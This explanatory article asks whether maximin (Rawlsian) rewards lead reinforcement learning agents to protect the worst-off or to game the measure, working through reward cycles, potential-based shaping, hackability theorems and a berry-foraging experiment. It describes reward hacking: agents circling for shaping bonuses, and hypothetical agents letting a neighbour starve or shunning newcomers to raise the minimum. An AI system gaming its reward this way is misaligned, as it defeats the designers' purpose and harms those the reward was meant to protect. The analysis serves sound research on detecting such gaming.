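# Whether maximin rewards make reinforcement learning agents protect the worst-off or game the measure

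## Maximin rewards and what it would mean to game one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a numerical signal. Designers who want the agent to treat others fairly must build fairness into that signal. One attempt is the maximin reward, which rises with the well-being of whoever is worst off in a group. "Maximin" is short for "maximise the minimum", and the idea is closely associated with the American political philosopher John Rawls.

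The direct evidence on how trained agents respond to maximin rewards comes from a few small simulations, such as games in which agents harvest berries. The agents may come to protect the worst-off, or they may raise the measure used to calculate the reward without making the worst-off any better off.

### How an agent learns from reward

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard model, the Markov decision process, before adding a maximin reward to it. At each time step the agent is in a state, which might record its position on a grid, how much food it carries and how healthy its neighbours are. The agent takes an action, such as stepping left or handing over a berry. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to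 actions, or to probabilities of actions.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the sum of rewards from a given time step onwards. If a task has no natural end, that sum could grow without limit, so designers multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.9 then gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent does not know at first how the environment works, so it has to explore. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the expected return from each action in each state, corrects the estimates as rewards come in, and favours the action with the highest estimate.

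Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on this process. For example, *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is easy to construct solutions that have optimal regret but do unacceptably on fairness. Regret is the gap between an algorithm's performance and the best possible performance.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds an extra reward to the environment's reward to steer learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) distinguishes the "true underlying" reward from the designed one, and the learner's goal is still a policy that does best on the true reward. One kind of addition, potential-based shaping, provably leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. A designer who wants a selfish forager to share its food needs an addition that changes them, and so must judge the result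 by a standard other than the environment's reward.

Learning becomes harder when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment includes the others, whose policies keep changing, so an action that worked early in training may stop working later. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a problem in its own right. A designer can avoid it by training one policy that controls every agent (central control), but that policy has many more actions to choose from. With three agents and six possible actions each, it must choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions at every step. Under independent control, each agent chooses among only six, but the agents have to learn to coordinate.

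### Rawls's principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his answer puts equal basic liberties first. It then allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged. That last condition is the difference principle. A maximin reward keeps it but leaves out the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls ranked above it.

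Rawls also uses "maximin" for a rule for choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought this rule reasonable only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, can live with the guaranteed minimum, and could not live with the worst outcomes of the alternatives. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the rule and the criterion of distributive equity "two very different things". Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a reward of each type. One uses the worst among the possible future returns, whoever they belong to, and the other uses the expected return of the agent who would be worst off. Only the second is a maximin reward in the sense used here.

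Rawls applied his difference principle to what he called the basic structure of society: the constitution, the economic system and its property laws, and the family. A maximin reward applies the same formula to single actions or to episodes, which are runs of a simulation from start to finish. The economist Harsanyi had already attacked the principle with small cases in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Under the difference principle, the dying man gets the drug. Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi found the reply inept, since a health service that allocates staff among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice, and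 he asked what number of people could possibly separate micro from macro.

Harsanyi is persuasive that the number of people doesn't alter the verdict, but the length of time does. If two agents take turns, one eating ten berries today and the other ten tomorrow, the minimum is zero on each day, although each has eaten ten over the two days. A designer who uses Rawls's formula as a reward has to choose the period over which to measure the minimum, and Rawls's theory of institutions offers little help with that choice.

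### The minimum beside other measures

Write u_i for the well-being of agent i. The maximin measure of a group's welfare is W = min over i of u_i. Economists and designers also use the sum, the Nash product (all the values multiplied together) and the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all have the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. For n agents with average well-being m, the Gini index adds up |u_i − u_j| over all ordered pairs and divides by 2n²m. Take three agents and two allocations, (4,4,4) and (3,9,9):

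| Measure | (4,4,4) | (3,9,9) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4 | 3 | (4,4,4) |
| Sum | 12 | 21 | (3,9,9) |
| Nash product | 64 | 243 | (3,9,9) |
| Gini index | 0 | 24/126 ≈ 0.19 | (4,4,4) |

The minimum favours the equal allocation even though two agents lose five units each so that the third can gain one. The Nash product penalises very low values more than the sum does, and it is zero if any agent's value is zero. Here it still favours the unequal allocation, because the gains of the other two agents outweigh the third's loss.

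The Gini index agrees with the minimum in this case for a different reason. It responds only to relative shares, so (1,1,1) scores as well as (4,4,4). If the two richer agents in (3,9,9) lose six units each and nobody receives them, the Gini index drops from 0.19 to 0, but the minimum stays at 3 and nobody is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it makes a falling Gini index poor evidence that anyone protected the worst-off.

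A reward computed from the minimum alone scores (3,9,9) and (3,3,3) the same. Rawls's refinement, which Harsanyi describes in a footnote, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on.

Psychology still gives designers one reason to prefer the minimum. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked online participants to act as a hotel manager choosing one drink for two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the guests' combined enjoyment of the four drinks was 7, 13, 15 and 14, and the less happy guest's enjoyment was 3, 5, 4 and 2. A manager who cares about the total would serve the third drink, while one who cares about the less happy guest would serve the second.

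The choices fitted maximin best. In the basic version of the task, they beat random choosing by 19.7 standard errors on the minimum, compared with 11.2 on the sum and 10.9 on equality between the guests. The minimum also ranked first when a robot did the serving, when the guests were friends, and when they were strangers. Each version had between 33 and 36 participants.

Support for maximin weakened in the version modelled on Rawls's thought experiment. Participants learned that they were one of the two guests, but not which one, and their choices matched the sum slightly better than the minimum (8.7 standard errors against 7.8). A model fitted to the pooled choices still gave the minimum a narrow edge, with a weight of 0.52 to the sum's 0.48. Gates and colleagues suggest that these participants may have treated the task more like a gamble. Earlier studies had also been mixed. In a 1984 study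 they discuss, 82% of participants chose the maximin division of fruit when the recipients needed it for their health, but only 28% did when the recipients merely differed in taste. The experiments support the claim that people often want an outside helper to look after the less happy person, but the stakes were low, there were two recipients, and no option left anyone with nothing. Gates and colleagues add that it is not clear decision-makers should automatically copy such intuitions.

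### Who receives the reward

The formula for W leaves open which agent gets paid for raising it. In a maximin bonus, each agent keeps its own reward and earns something extra when the group's minimum rises; *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) builds maximin into individual agents in this way. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose a close relative for a single learner among agents whose behaviour is fixed. On the step that ends its episode, the learner receives

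α₁ · r₁ + γ · min over i of (α_i · expected future return of agent i),

where r₁ is its own reward for that step. The weights α, which they call caring coefficients, set how much the learner's own reward and the prospects of the others count. With α₁ at zero the learner ignores its own reward altogether.

Under a group minimum reward, every agent receives only the score of the worst-off, so if three agents have 3, 9 and 9 berries, each receives 3. An agent with nine berries earns nothing by picking a tenth for itself, but it earns more when the poorest agent gets a fourth, whoever supplied it. This makes learning harder, because an idle agent receives the same reward as the one that helped.

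The minimum can also be the objective of a central planner, a single policy that controls all the agents and tries to maximize the worst-off agent's return. The planner can make a rich agent give up its harvest. If the planner raises the minimum, the task allows it to rise, but this is weak evidence that agents that learn separately and keep their private rewards would raise it too. Their problem is harder because sharing may reduce their own rewards.

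### Gaming as a matter of outcomes

Gaming means raising the rewarded measure in a way that defeats its purpose. It is also called specification gaming or reward hacking, and theorists have formally defined the latter. A simpler test is enough for experiments. It requires two measurements from the same runs. The rewarded measure is the quantity the program uses to compute the reward. The held-out measure reflects the same purpose, but the program doesn't use it to compute the reward. Agents have gamed a maximin reward if the rewarded minimum is higher than among otherwise identical agents trained without that reward, but the held-out minimum is not.

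Suppose the program scores well-being as health plus berries carried, and the aim is for no agent to go hungry. Berries eaten would be a sensible held-out measure. Training raises the lowest score from 3 to 6. If the hungriest agent used to eat two berries per episode and now eats five, the others have protected it. If it still eats two, and the extra points come from berries its neighbours gave it shortly before the episode ended, they have gamed the reward.

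The comparison depends on a good held-out measure. Researchers should choose it before they see the results, because otherwise they could try measures until they found one that supported the conclusion they wanted, whether gaming or its absence. The measure must also have room to improve, because if the hungriest agent already eats all it can, an unchanged result isn't evidence for or against gaming. Finally, researchers must recompute the minimum on the held-out measure, because the agent with the lowest score may not be the one that eats least.

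A maximin reward can produce a bad result without being gamed. When Harsanyi's doctor gives the antibiotic to the dying patient, that patient does live longer. Anyone who objects to this outcome is objecting to the maximin principle, and a better measure of well-being would not resolve the objection.

A loophole in a reward formula shows only that an agent could game it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point one out in their own approach. The learner's reward includes the others' future returns only when its episode ends, so a learner that has left them with bad prospects can put off the penalty by never finishing. For the version that uses expected returns instead of the minimum, they prove that an optimal policy does finish, provided that there is no discounting, every step gives the learner a negative reward, and some policy is sure to reach an end. Both the loophole and the proof concern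 optimal behavior, not the observed behavior of a trained agent. In many experiments, the rewarded minimum rose but nobody reported a held-out measure. Those results are equally compatible with gaming and protection.

None of this depends on what an agent "really" wants, because the simulation logs both scores and meals, and anyone can compare them. But if the agent with the lowest score was always the hungriest during training, a policy that feeds the hungry and a policy that raises the lowest score would behave identically there, so no one can tell from the training log which policy training produced.

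To test whether a policy tracks the measure or its purpose, a researcher can stop the learning and place the agents in a new situation where the lowest score no longer identifies the worst-off agent. For instance, the agent with the lowest score might be well fed while another with a higher score is starving. If food still goes to the agent with the lowest score, this suggests that the policy tracks the measure, whereas a switch to the starving agent suggests something closer to the purpose. If deliveries stop, the cause may only be the unfamiliar surroundings, so the researcher also has to check that the agents can still find food and hand it over there.

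## Theory: what a maximin reward pays for

A designer can work out on paper which behaviour a reward formula favours before training any agents. This reveals loopholes, but only an experiment can show whether an agent would find them.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it by following the scoring rules without achieving the goal. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent exploits a glitch or omission in the environment. A flawed reward usually needs a new formula, while a faulty environment needs repairs or explicit constraints. Most loopholes in maximin rewards are flaws in the formula and can be found with simple arithmetic.

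### Paying for every rise

Suppose a forager receives +0.4 whenever the lowest well-being in its group rises and −0.4 whenever it falls, however large the change. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* gives a general formula that works this way, although its experiments apply the penalty under a slightly different rule. If the minimum rises from 5 to 6, 7 and then 8 before falling back to 5, the forager receives three bonuses and one penalty, for a total of +0.8. It can repeat the cycle for another +0.8 without any lasting rise in the minimum.

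The bonus also rewards delay. Lifting the minimum from 5 to 8 with one delivery of food earns 0.4, but three smaller deliveries earn 1.2, and the hungry neighbour waits longer for the last of its food. The total would also be 1.2 if the minimum rose from 5 to 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 and then fell to 1.

The cycle needs slow rises and a sudden fall, which not every environment allows. A forager could run it if it can hand over berries one at a time and take three back at once, but this version is impossible if foragers can only give. One could argue that the cycle does some good, because the worst-off agent was better off for three steps if well-being means comfort at each moment. But that agent gained nothing lasting if well-being means a stock of food. The bonus is 0.8 under both definitions.

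Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the same flaw with a bicycle. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal pays 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back now earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1 together, so with no discounting, circling forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. Here a trained agent did find the loophole, though its reward had nothing to do with the worst-off.

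### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known "bugs" of this type to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the learner's discount factor. For a maximin reward, the natural potential is the lowest well-being in the group, Φ(s) = min over i of u_i(s).

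To see why cycles no longer pay, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps, and discount each one as the learner would:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every other term in the middle. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

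With no discounting (γ = 1), the total is the final minimum less the initial one, so the cycle earns 5 − 5 = 0:

| Change in the minimum | Bonus by sign | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 6 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| 6 → 7 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.3 |
| 7 → 8 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 8 → 5 | −0.4 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Total | +0.8 | 0 | −1.72 after discounting |

A group whose minimum stays at 5 for all four steps receives the same −1.72 as the cycle in the last column, so the cycle is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. This result depends on the γ in the formula. If a designer instead rewards the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the learner discounts at 0.9, the cycle is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 3 × 0.729 ≈ +0.52, while standing still is worth 0. The gains come early and the loss comes late, so discounting shrinks the loss more.

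If the task has no end and γ is below 1, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) show in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the return with shaping then equals the return without it minus Φ(s₀). Every policy starts from the same state and loses the same amount, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies.

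In tasks that end, the final state must also have a potential of zero, according to Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2018) in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They credit this result to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. If the final potential is not zero, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains in the sum, and a policy can earn more by ending the episode with a high minimum.

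### Why the repair cannot make a selfish agent share

A forager has nine berries, its neighbour has three, and each berry the forager keeps earns it a reward of 1. Without shaping, its best policy is to keep them all. Suppose the designer adds potential-based shaping without discounting, using the smaller of the two berry counts as the potential. If the forager gives away a berry, the potential rises from 3 to 4 and the forager immediately receives +1. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero from 4 instead of from 3, so the forager loses an extra 1. The gain and the loss cancel, but the forager has one berry fewer, so keeping them all is still its best policy.

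In a task without an end, lower shaping rewards on later steps gradually cancel the forager's bonus. At γ = 0.9, raising the minimum from 3 to 4 makes the shaping reward for that step 0.9 higher than it would have been. From then on, each step's shaping reward is −0.4 instead of −0.3. Discounted and added up, those differences of 0.1 also come to 0.9.

Devlin and Kudenko extend the result to several learners. The usual reference point in that setting is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the telescoping sum applies to the remaining agent, so potential-based shaping neither creates nor destroys equilibria. For example, if universal hoarding was the only equilibrium before shaping, it is still the only one afterwards. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) give a second proof.

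Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as starting its estimates at Φ, which experience can then correct. They tested this in a small game for two agents. One agent's opening move leads either to a safe state with a reward of 9 or to a state in which both agents pick a letter. The reward there is 10 if the letters match and −10 if they don't.

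Over 100 repetitions of 100,000 episodes, unshaped agents settled on matching 72% of the time. Potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100%. Potentials that favoured a mismatch lowered it to 0%, but those agents settled on the safe state because a mismatch was never an equilibrium. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave ordinary bonuses, including 30 for entering the mismatch state, the agents learned to mismatch.

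Shaping with the minimum might therefore help where fair behaviour is already stable. Foragers who meet repeatedly may all do well by sharing if anyone who hoards stops receiving food. Elsewhere, a designer needs a bonus outside the potential-based class to change what selfish agents do. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any such bonus may make the learned policy worse by the original reward. A maximin designer accepts some of this loss, since a forager that shares earns less by the original reward. But the general guarantee no longer holds, so the designer has to check each environment for cycles.

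One compromise is to deliberately break the condition on final states by letting the last state keep its potential. The undiscounted total is then the final minimum minus the initial one. Doubling the potential would reward the forager with 2 for a lasting rise that takes one of its berries, so sharing becomes worthwhile, and neither cycles nor split deliveries add any reward. But the total doesn't depend on when the minimum rises, so a forager could let its neighbour go hungry for the whole episode and hand over the food on the last step.

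### When to take the minimum

Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The designer can take the minimum across agents before or after averaging over episodes. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, average first and take the lowest of the agents' expected returns. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define the maximin objective in the same way, but over several reward functions instead of several agents. The expected minimum reverses the order by taking the lowest return in each episode and then averaging those.

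| Policy for two agents | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Always (10,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between (10,0) and (0,10) | 5 | 0 |
| Always (4,4) | 4 | 4 |

The minimum of expected returns ranks the coin flip above the certain (4,4), although the coin flip leaves an agent with nothing in every episode. The expected minimum ranks the certain (4,4) higher. The expected minimum can never exceed the minimum of expected returns, because the lowest return in any episode is no higher than each agent's return, so the average of the lowest returns is no higher than each agent's average.

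If the aim is that nobody goes hungry, the coin flip exploits a loophole in the minimum of expected returns. The loophole would be easy to miss because the average scores would be (5,5). But a coin flip is sometimes the fairest policy available. If there were one indivisible dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, many people would draw lots. The minimum of expected returns is higher for a lottery than for always treating the same patient. The expected minimum is zero under both policies, so it gives a learner no reason to avoid favouritism. A designer has to decide whether fairness means equal chances or a decent result every time.

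How the program calculates the reward often determines whether agents maximise the expected minimum return or the minimum of their expected returns. If every agent receives the lowest individual total as its reward at the end of each episode, ordinary learners will maximise the expected minimum, because they maximise expected reward. Raising the minimum of expected returns requires estimates of each agent's average return over many episodes.

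The same choice arises within an episode. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can repeatedly choose between an action that gives one unit of one reward and an action that gives one unit of another. The best choice may depend on how much of each it has already collected. Suppose each reward goes to a different person and the agent chooses twice. If it flips a coin each time, half the episodes end at (1,1) and the rest at (2,0) or (0,2). Each person's expected return is 1, so the minimum of the expected returns is 1, but the expected minimum is 0.5. An agent that remembers whom it served first and then serves the other scores 1 on both measures.

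### Who counts

The minimum also depends on which agents the program counts. If three agents have well-being 1, 6 and 7, the minimum is 1. If the first agent dies and the program counts only the living, the minimum rises to 6. Feeding that agent until its well-being reached 4 would have raised the minimum only to 4.

A bonus for each rise in the group minimum gives the survivors the same 0.4 for the death as for a rescue. If the reward is instead the group minimum at every step, the death raises each survivor's reward from 1 to 6 per step for as long as they all stay alive and well. They could cause the death by withholding food, without attacking anyone. Potential-based shaping would add 5 for the death and subtract it later, so it would add no lasting reason to let anyone die.

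Both the environment and the formula contribute to this loophole, which illustrates why *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary between its categories fuzzy. For example, the simulation in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* removes dead agents from the grid. The designer of such a simulation must decide separately whether to include dead agents when calculating the minimum.

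Keeping dead agents in the minimum at zero removes the incentive. But after one death, the minimum is then 0 for the rest of the episode, whatever the survivors do, so the agents no longer gain reward by feeding the next-hungriest agent. Ending the episode at the first death avoids this, but if most steps carry a negative reward, the agents could then gain from an early death.

A maximin reward can also encourage agents to turn newcomers away. If an agent with 2 berries joins three agents with 4 each, the minimum falls from 4 to 2, even if joining raised the newcomer's own count from 1 to 2. Similarly, if each agent's reward counts only the neighbours it can see, the agent can raise the minimum by walking away from a starving one. A designer can avoid both problems by fixing the list of agents at the start, at least when the population is known in advance.

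### Ties above the minimum, and leximin

A reward based only on the minimum scores (3,3,3) and (3,9,9) equally, so levelling down from the second to the first does not reduce the reward. Mandal and Gan formulate the objection as an axiom, Pareto optimality, which the minimum violates: if one policy gives somebody a higher expected return than another policy does, and nobody a lower one, a fairness measure must rank it higher.

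A maximin reward can also fail to discourage theft between richer agents. If the agents have (3,9,9), one of the richer two could take six units from the other and produce (3,3,15). The minimum is still 3, so the maximin reward doesn't change, and the taker profits if it also keeps its private reward. A maximin reward protects only the worst-off agent, so an agent that is even slightly better off has no protection until it falls below everyone else.

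Leximin, Rawls's refinement of maximin, settles both cases by breaking ties from the second-worst-off upwards. It ranks (3,9,9) above both (3,3,3) and (3,3,15), because the second-lowest value is 9 in the first and 3 in the other two. Leximin keeps maximin's strict priority at every rank, so (3,4,4) beats (3,3,100) because one more unit for the second-worst-off outweighs 96 more for the best-off.

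An agent needs its reward as a single number. If well-being takes only whole values from 0 to 9, three people's values can be written, lowest first, as a three-digit number. (3,3,3) becomes 333, (3,9,9) becomes 399 and (4,4,4) becomes 444, and comparing these numbers gives the leximin ranking. This method weights the lowest value by 100, the next by 10 and the highest by 1. Mandal and Gan discuss a general family of such measures, generalised Gini welfare, in which worse-off agents never have a smaller weight than better-off ones. These measures satisfy Pareto optimality as long as every weight is above zero.

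The weighted sum fails when well-being can take any fractional value. With the same weights, (3.1, 3.1, 3.1) scores 344.1 and (3, 9, 9) scores 399, although the first has the higher minimum. Steeper weights reduce such errors but cannot remove them all, because no single number can reproduce leximin on a continuous scale. Steeper weights also make differences among the better-off count for so little that a learner may struggle to detect them.

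Mandal and Gan choose the Nash product, the only measure that satisfies all four of their axioms, apart from rescalings that preserve its order. The axiom that separates it from the generalised Gini measures requires that only the ratios between each agent's returns under different policies matter. Suppose one policy gives two agents (2, 3) and another gives them (1, 5). The minimum is higher under the first policy. If the designer measures the second agent's returns in units ten times as large, the pairs become (2, 0.3) and (1, 0.5), and the minimum is higher under the second policy. The Nash product is higher under the first policy in both cases.

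Maximin's dependence on the scale of measurement is a weakness if the units are arbitrary. A minimum over "health" for one robot and "battery charge" for another may protect whichever robot has the smaller numbers. An agent could also exploit this dependence by feigning need. But protecting the worst-off requires comparing agents on a common scale, so anyone with that aim should reject an axiom that ignores the scale. The Nash product does give everyone some protection. Mandal and Gan prove that, with n agents, the policy that maximises it gives each agent at least 1/n of what that agent would receive under the maximin policy. For three agents the guarantee is one third, which may be too little for an agent already near starvation.

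### Whether any proxy for the minimum is safe

The loopholes so far came from looking at formulas one at a time. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: when can improving a proxy reward never make things worse by the true reward? The proxy is the reward used for training, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

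J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

and otherwise it is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, none of the robot's eight possible choices of rooms scores higher on the proxy than a choice the owner prefers.

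An unhackable proxy can still be gamed, by the test used for maximin rewards. A robot that switches from the kitchen to the attic raises this proxy from 0 to 1, while the true reward stays at 1 out of a possible 3. Skalse and colleagues allow such cases because the true reward doesn't fall. The maximin test would count this as gaming because the rewarded measure rises and the held-out measure doesn't.

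Even this assurance disappears when the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the first policy higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The same holds over just the policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or just those that are nearly deterministic. For any finite set of policies, however, there are always unhackable pairs that differ in a meaningful way.

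The proof relies on expected return being linear for ordinary rewards. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action in each state multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later uses discounted. If policies are plotted with these frequencies as coordinates, the expected return from an ordinary reward forms a uniform slope. When two rewards slope in different directions, an agent whose policy is away from the edge of the possible policies can always change it slightly to raise its return under one reward and lower it under the other.

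Under an ordinary reward, a coin flip between two policies scores the average of their scores. The minimum of expected returns doesn't follow this rule. Policies with expected returns of (10,0) and (0,10) each score 0, but a coin flip between them scores 5. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward, computed from the current state and action, ranks all policies by the minimum of several expected returns, unless one of those returns is the lowest under every policy. An ordinary reward can reproduce a ranking based on several returns only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of the individual rewards. They compare this result to a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi, the critic of the maximin principle, on when a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

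Skalse and Abate acknowledge that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some ordinary reward. But learners rarely reach the best policy in a complex environment, so how the reward ranks mediocre policies matters too. The best maximin policy may also depend on the past, as when an agent has to remember whom it served last, and the result doesn't cover such policies.

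The theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't cover a minimum of expected returns, and its conclusion fails for one. Suppose agent B always receives 5, while agent A receives anything from 0 to 10 depending on the policy. Let the true reward be A's expected return and the proxy be the lower of the two agents' expected returns. The proxy rises only when A's return rises, so the pair is unhackable even over random policies. Yet the two rankings differ, because the proxy ties a policy that gives A 6 with one that gives A 9.

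A minimum can still be hackable even though the theorem doesn't apply to it, so a designer has to check each one separately. Suppose the proxy is the lowest value of health plus berries carried by any agent, and the true objective is the lowest number of berries eaten by any agent. Stockpiling might score 6 on the proxy and 2 on the true objective, while sharing meals scores 3 and 5. This proxy is hackable because switching from sharing to stockpiling raises the proxy score but lowers the true one.

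The theorem covers many maximin rewards used in training. The lowest well-being at the current step is an ordinary reward, and so is a bonus for each rise in that minimum, since both depend only on the states before and after an action. The expected minimum of whole-episode totals also qualifies if the state includes a running total for each agent and there are finitely many possible totals. If the designer's purpose is also an ordinary reward, such as the food eaten at each step by the hungriest agent, the pair is hackable unless the two rank every policy alike or one of them values all policies equally. This applies to a single learner among agents with fixed behaviour, or to one policy that controls the whole group. Skalse and colleagues do not cover separate agents that all learn at once, and they restrict their proof to environments with finitely many states and actions.

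They admit that the definition is strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, even if no learner would ever reach either policy, and they write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also point out that a complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true score is fairly harmless, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. With a maximin reward, the dangerous policies are those that score well on the rewarded minimum, leave the worst-off agent no better off, and are easier to learn than policies that help it.

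## Experiments in which each agent gets a bonus for raising the minimum

Two experiments from the University of Bristol directly test a maximin bonus in groups where each agent learns its own policy. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, by Jessica Woodgate, Paul Marshall and Nirav Ajmeri (AAAI 2025), describes the more detailed one. The experiment compares groups of four agents that receive the bonus, called RAWL·E agents, with groups of four ordinary learners.

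### Two worlds with unequal access to berries

Each world is a grid with four agents and twelve berries. In the allotment world (16 × 4 squares), each agent can harvest only in its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In the capabilities world (8 × 4 squares), agents move freely, but short agents can see only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in the trees. An agent automatically picks up a berry on its square if it can harvest it. On each turn, an agent moves, eats a berry or throws one to another agent. Throws cross the grid and the borders between plots, so an agent with plenty can feed one it can't reach on foot.

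Eating a berry adds 0.1 to an agent's health, and every step subtracts 0.01. An agent whose health reaches zero dies and leaves the grid. A new berry grows at a random place whenever an agent eats one. An episode lasts 50 steps, or fewer if all four agents die. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri ran 2,000 test episodes for each type of society.

Their measure of well-being estimates how many days an agent has left to live, where a day is one step:

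well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

With these numbers, a berry is worth ten days whether it is in the agent's bag or in its stomach. Eating one moves 0.1 from the bag to health and leaves the score unchanged. The score rises earlier, when the agent picks up or catches the berry.

The agents learn with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. Each agent observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and everyone's well-being. A separate module records each agent's habits as if-then rules. A rule becomes a norm when 90% of the agents share it, so in a group of four, all of them must share it.

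### What each action earns

The bonus is not the only difference between the two societies' rewards:

| Event | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eats a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throws a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries to eat or throw when it can't | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Survives the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dies | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Raises the minimum | 0 | 0.4 |
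| Fails to raise the minimum | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri lowered some of the RAWL·E rewards so that the bonus would not give those agents more reward overall. But this also makes throwing more attractive relative to eating. A throw earns a baseline agent half as much as a meal, and it earns a RAWL·E agent five-eighths as much before any bonus. The penalty for a failed throw is also half as large for a RAWL·E agent as for a baseline agent, so it loses less reward when it tries throwing.

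The paper gives two versions of the last row. In its equation and pseudocode, the program subtracts 0.4 if the minimum is lower after an action than before it. In the description of the experiments, the program subtracts 0.4 if the agent could have raised the minimum but did something else. The pseudocode could not apply the second rule, because its only inputs are the well-being scores before and after the action, which don't show what another action would have achieved.

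The choice of rule affects whether sharing pays. Suppose an agent holds a berry and one neighbour is clearly the worst off. Leaving aside hunger and later steps, these are the immediate rewards:

| Reward scheme | Eat the berry | Throw it to the worst-off | Throw it to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RAWL·E, penalty for a fall | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| RAWL·E, penalty for a missed chance | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
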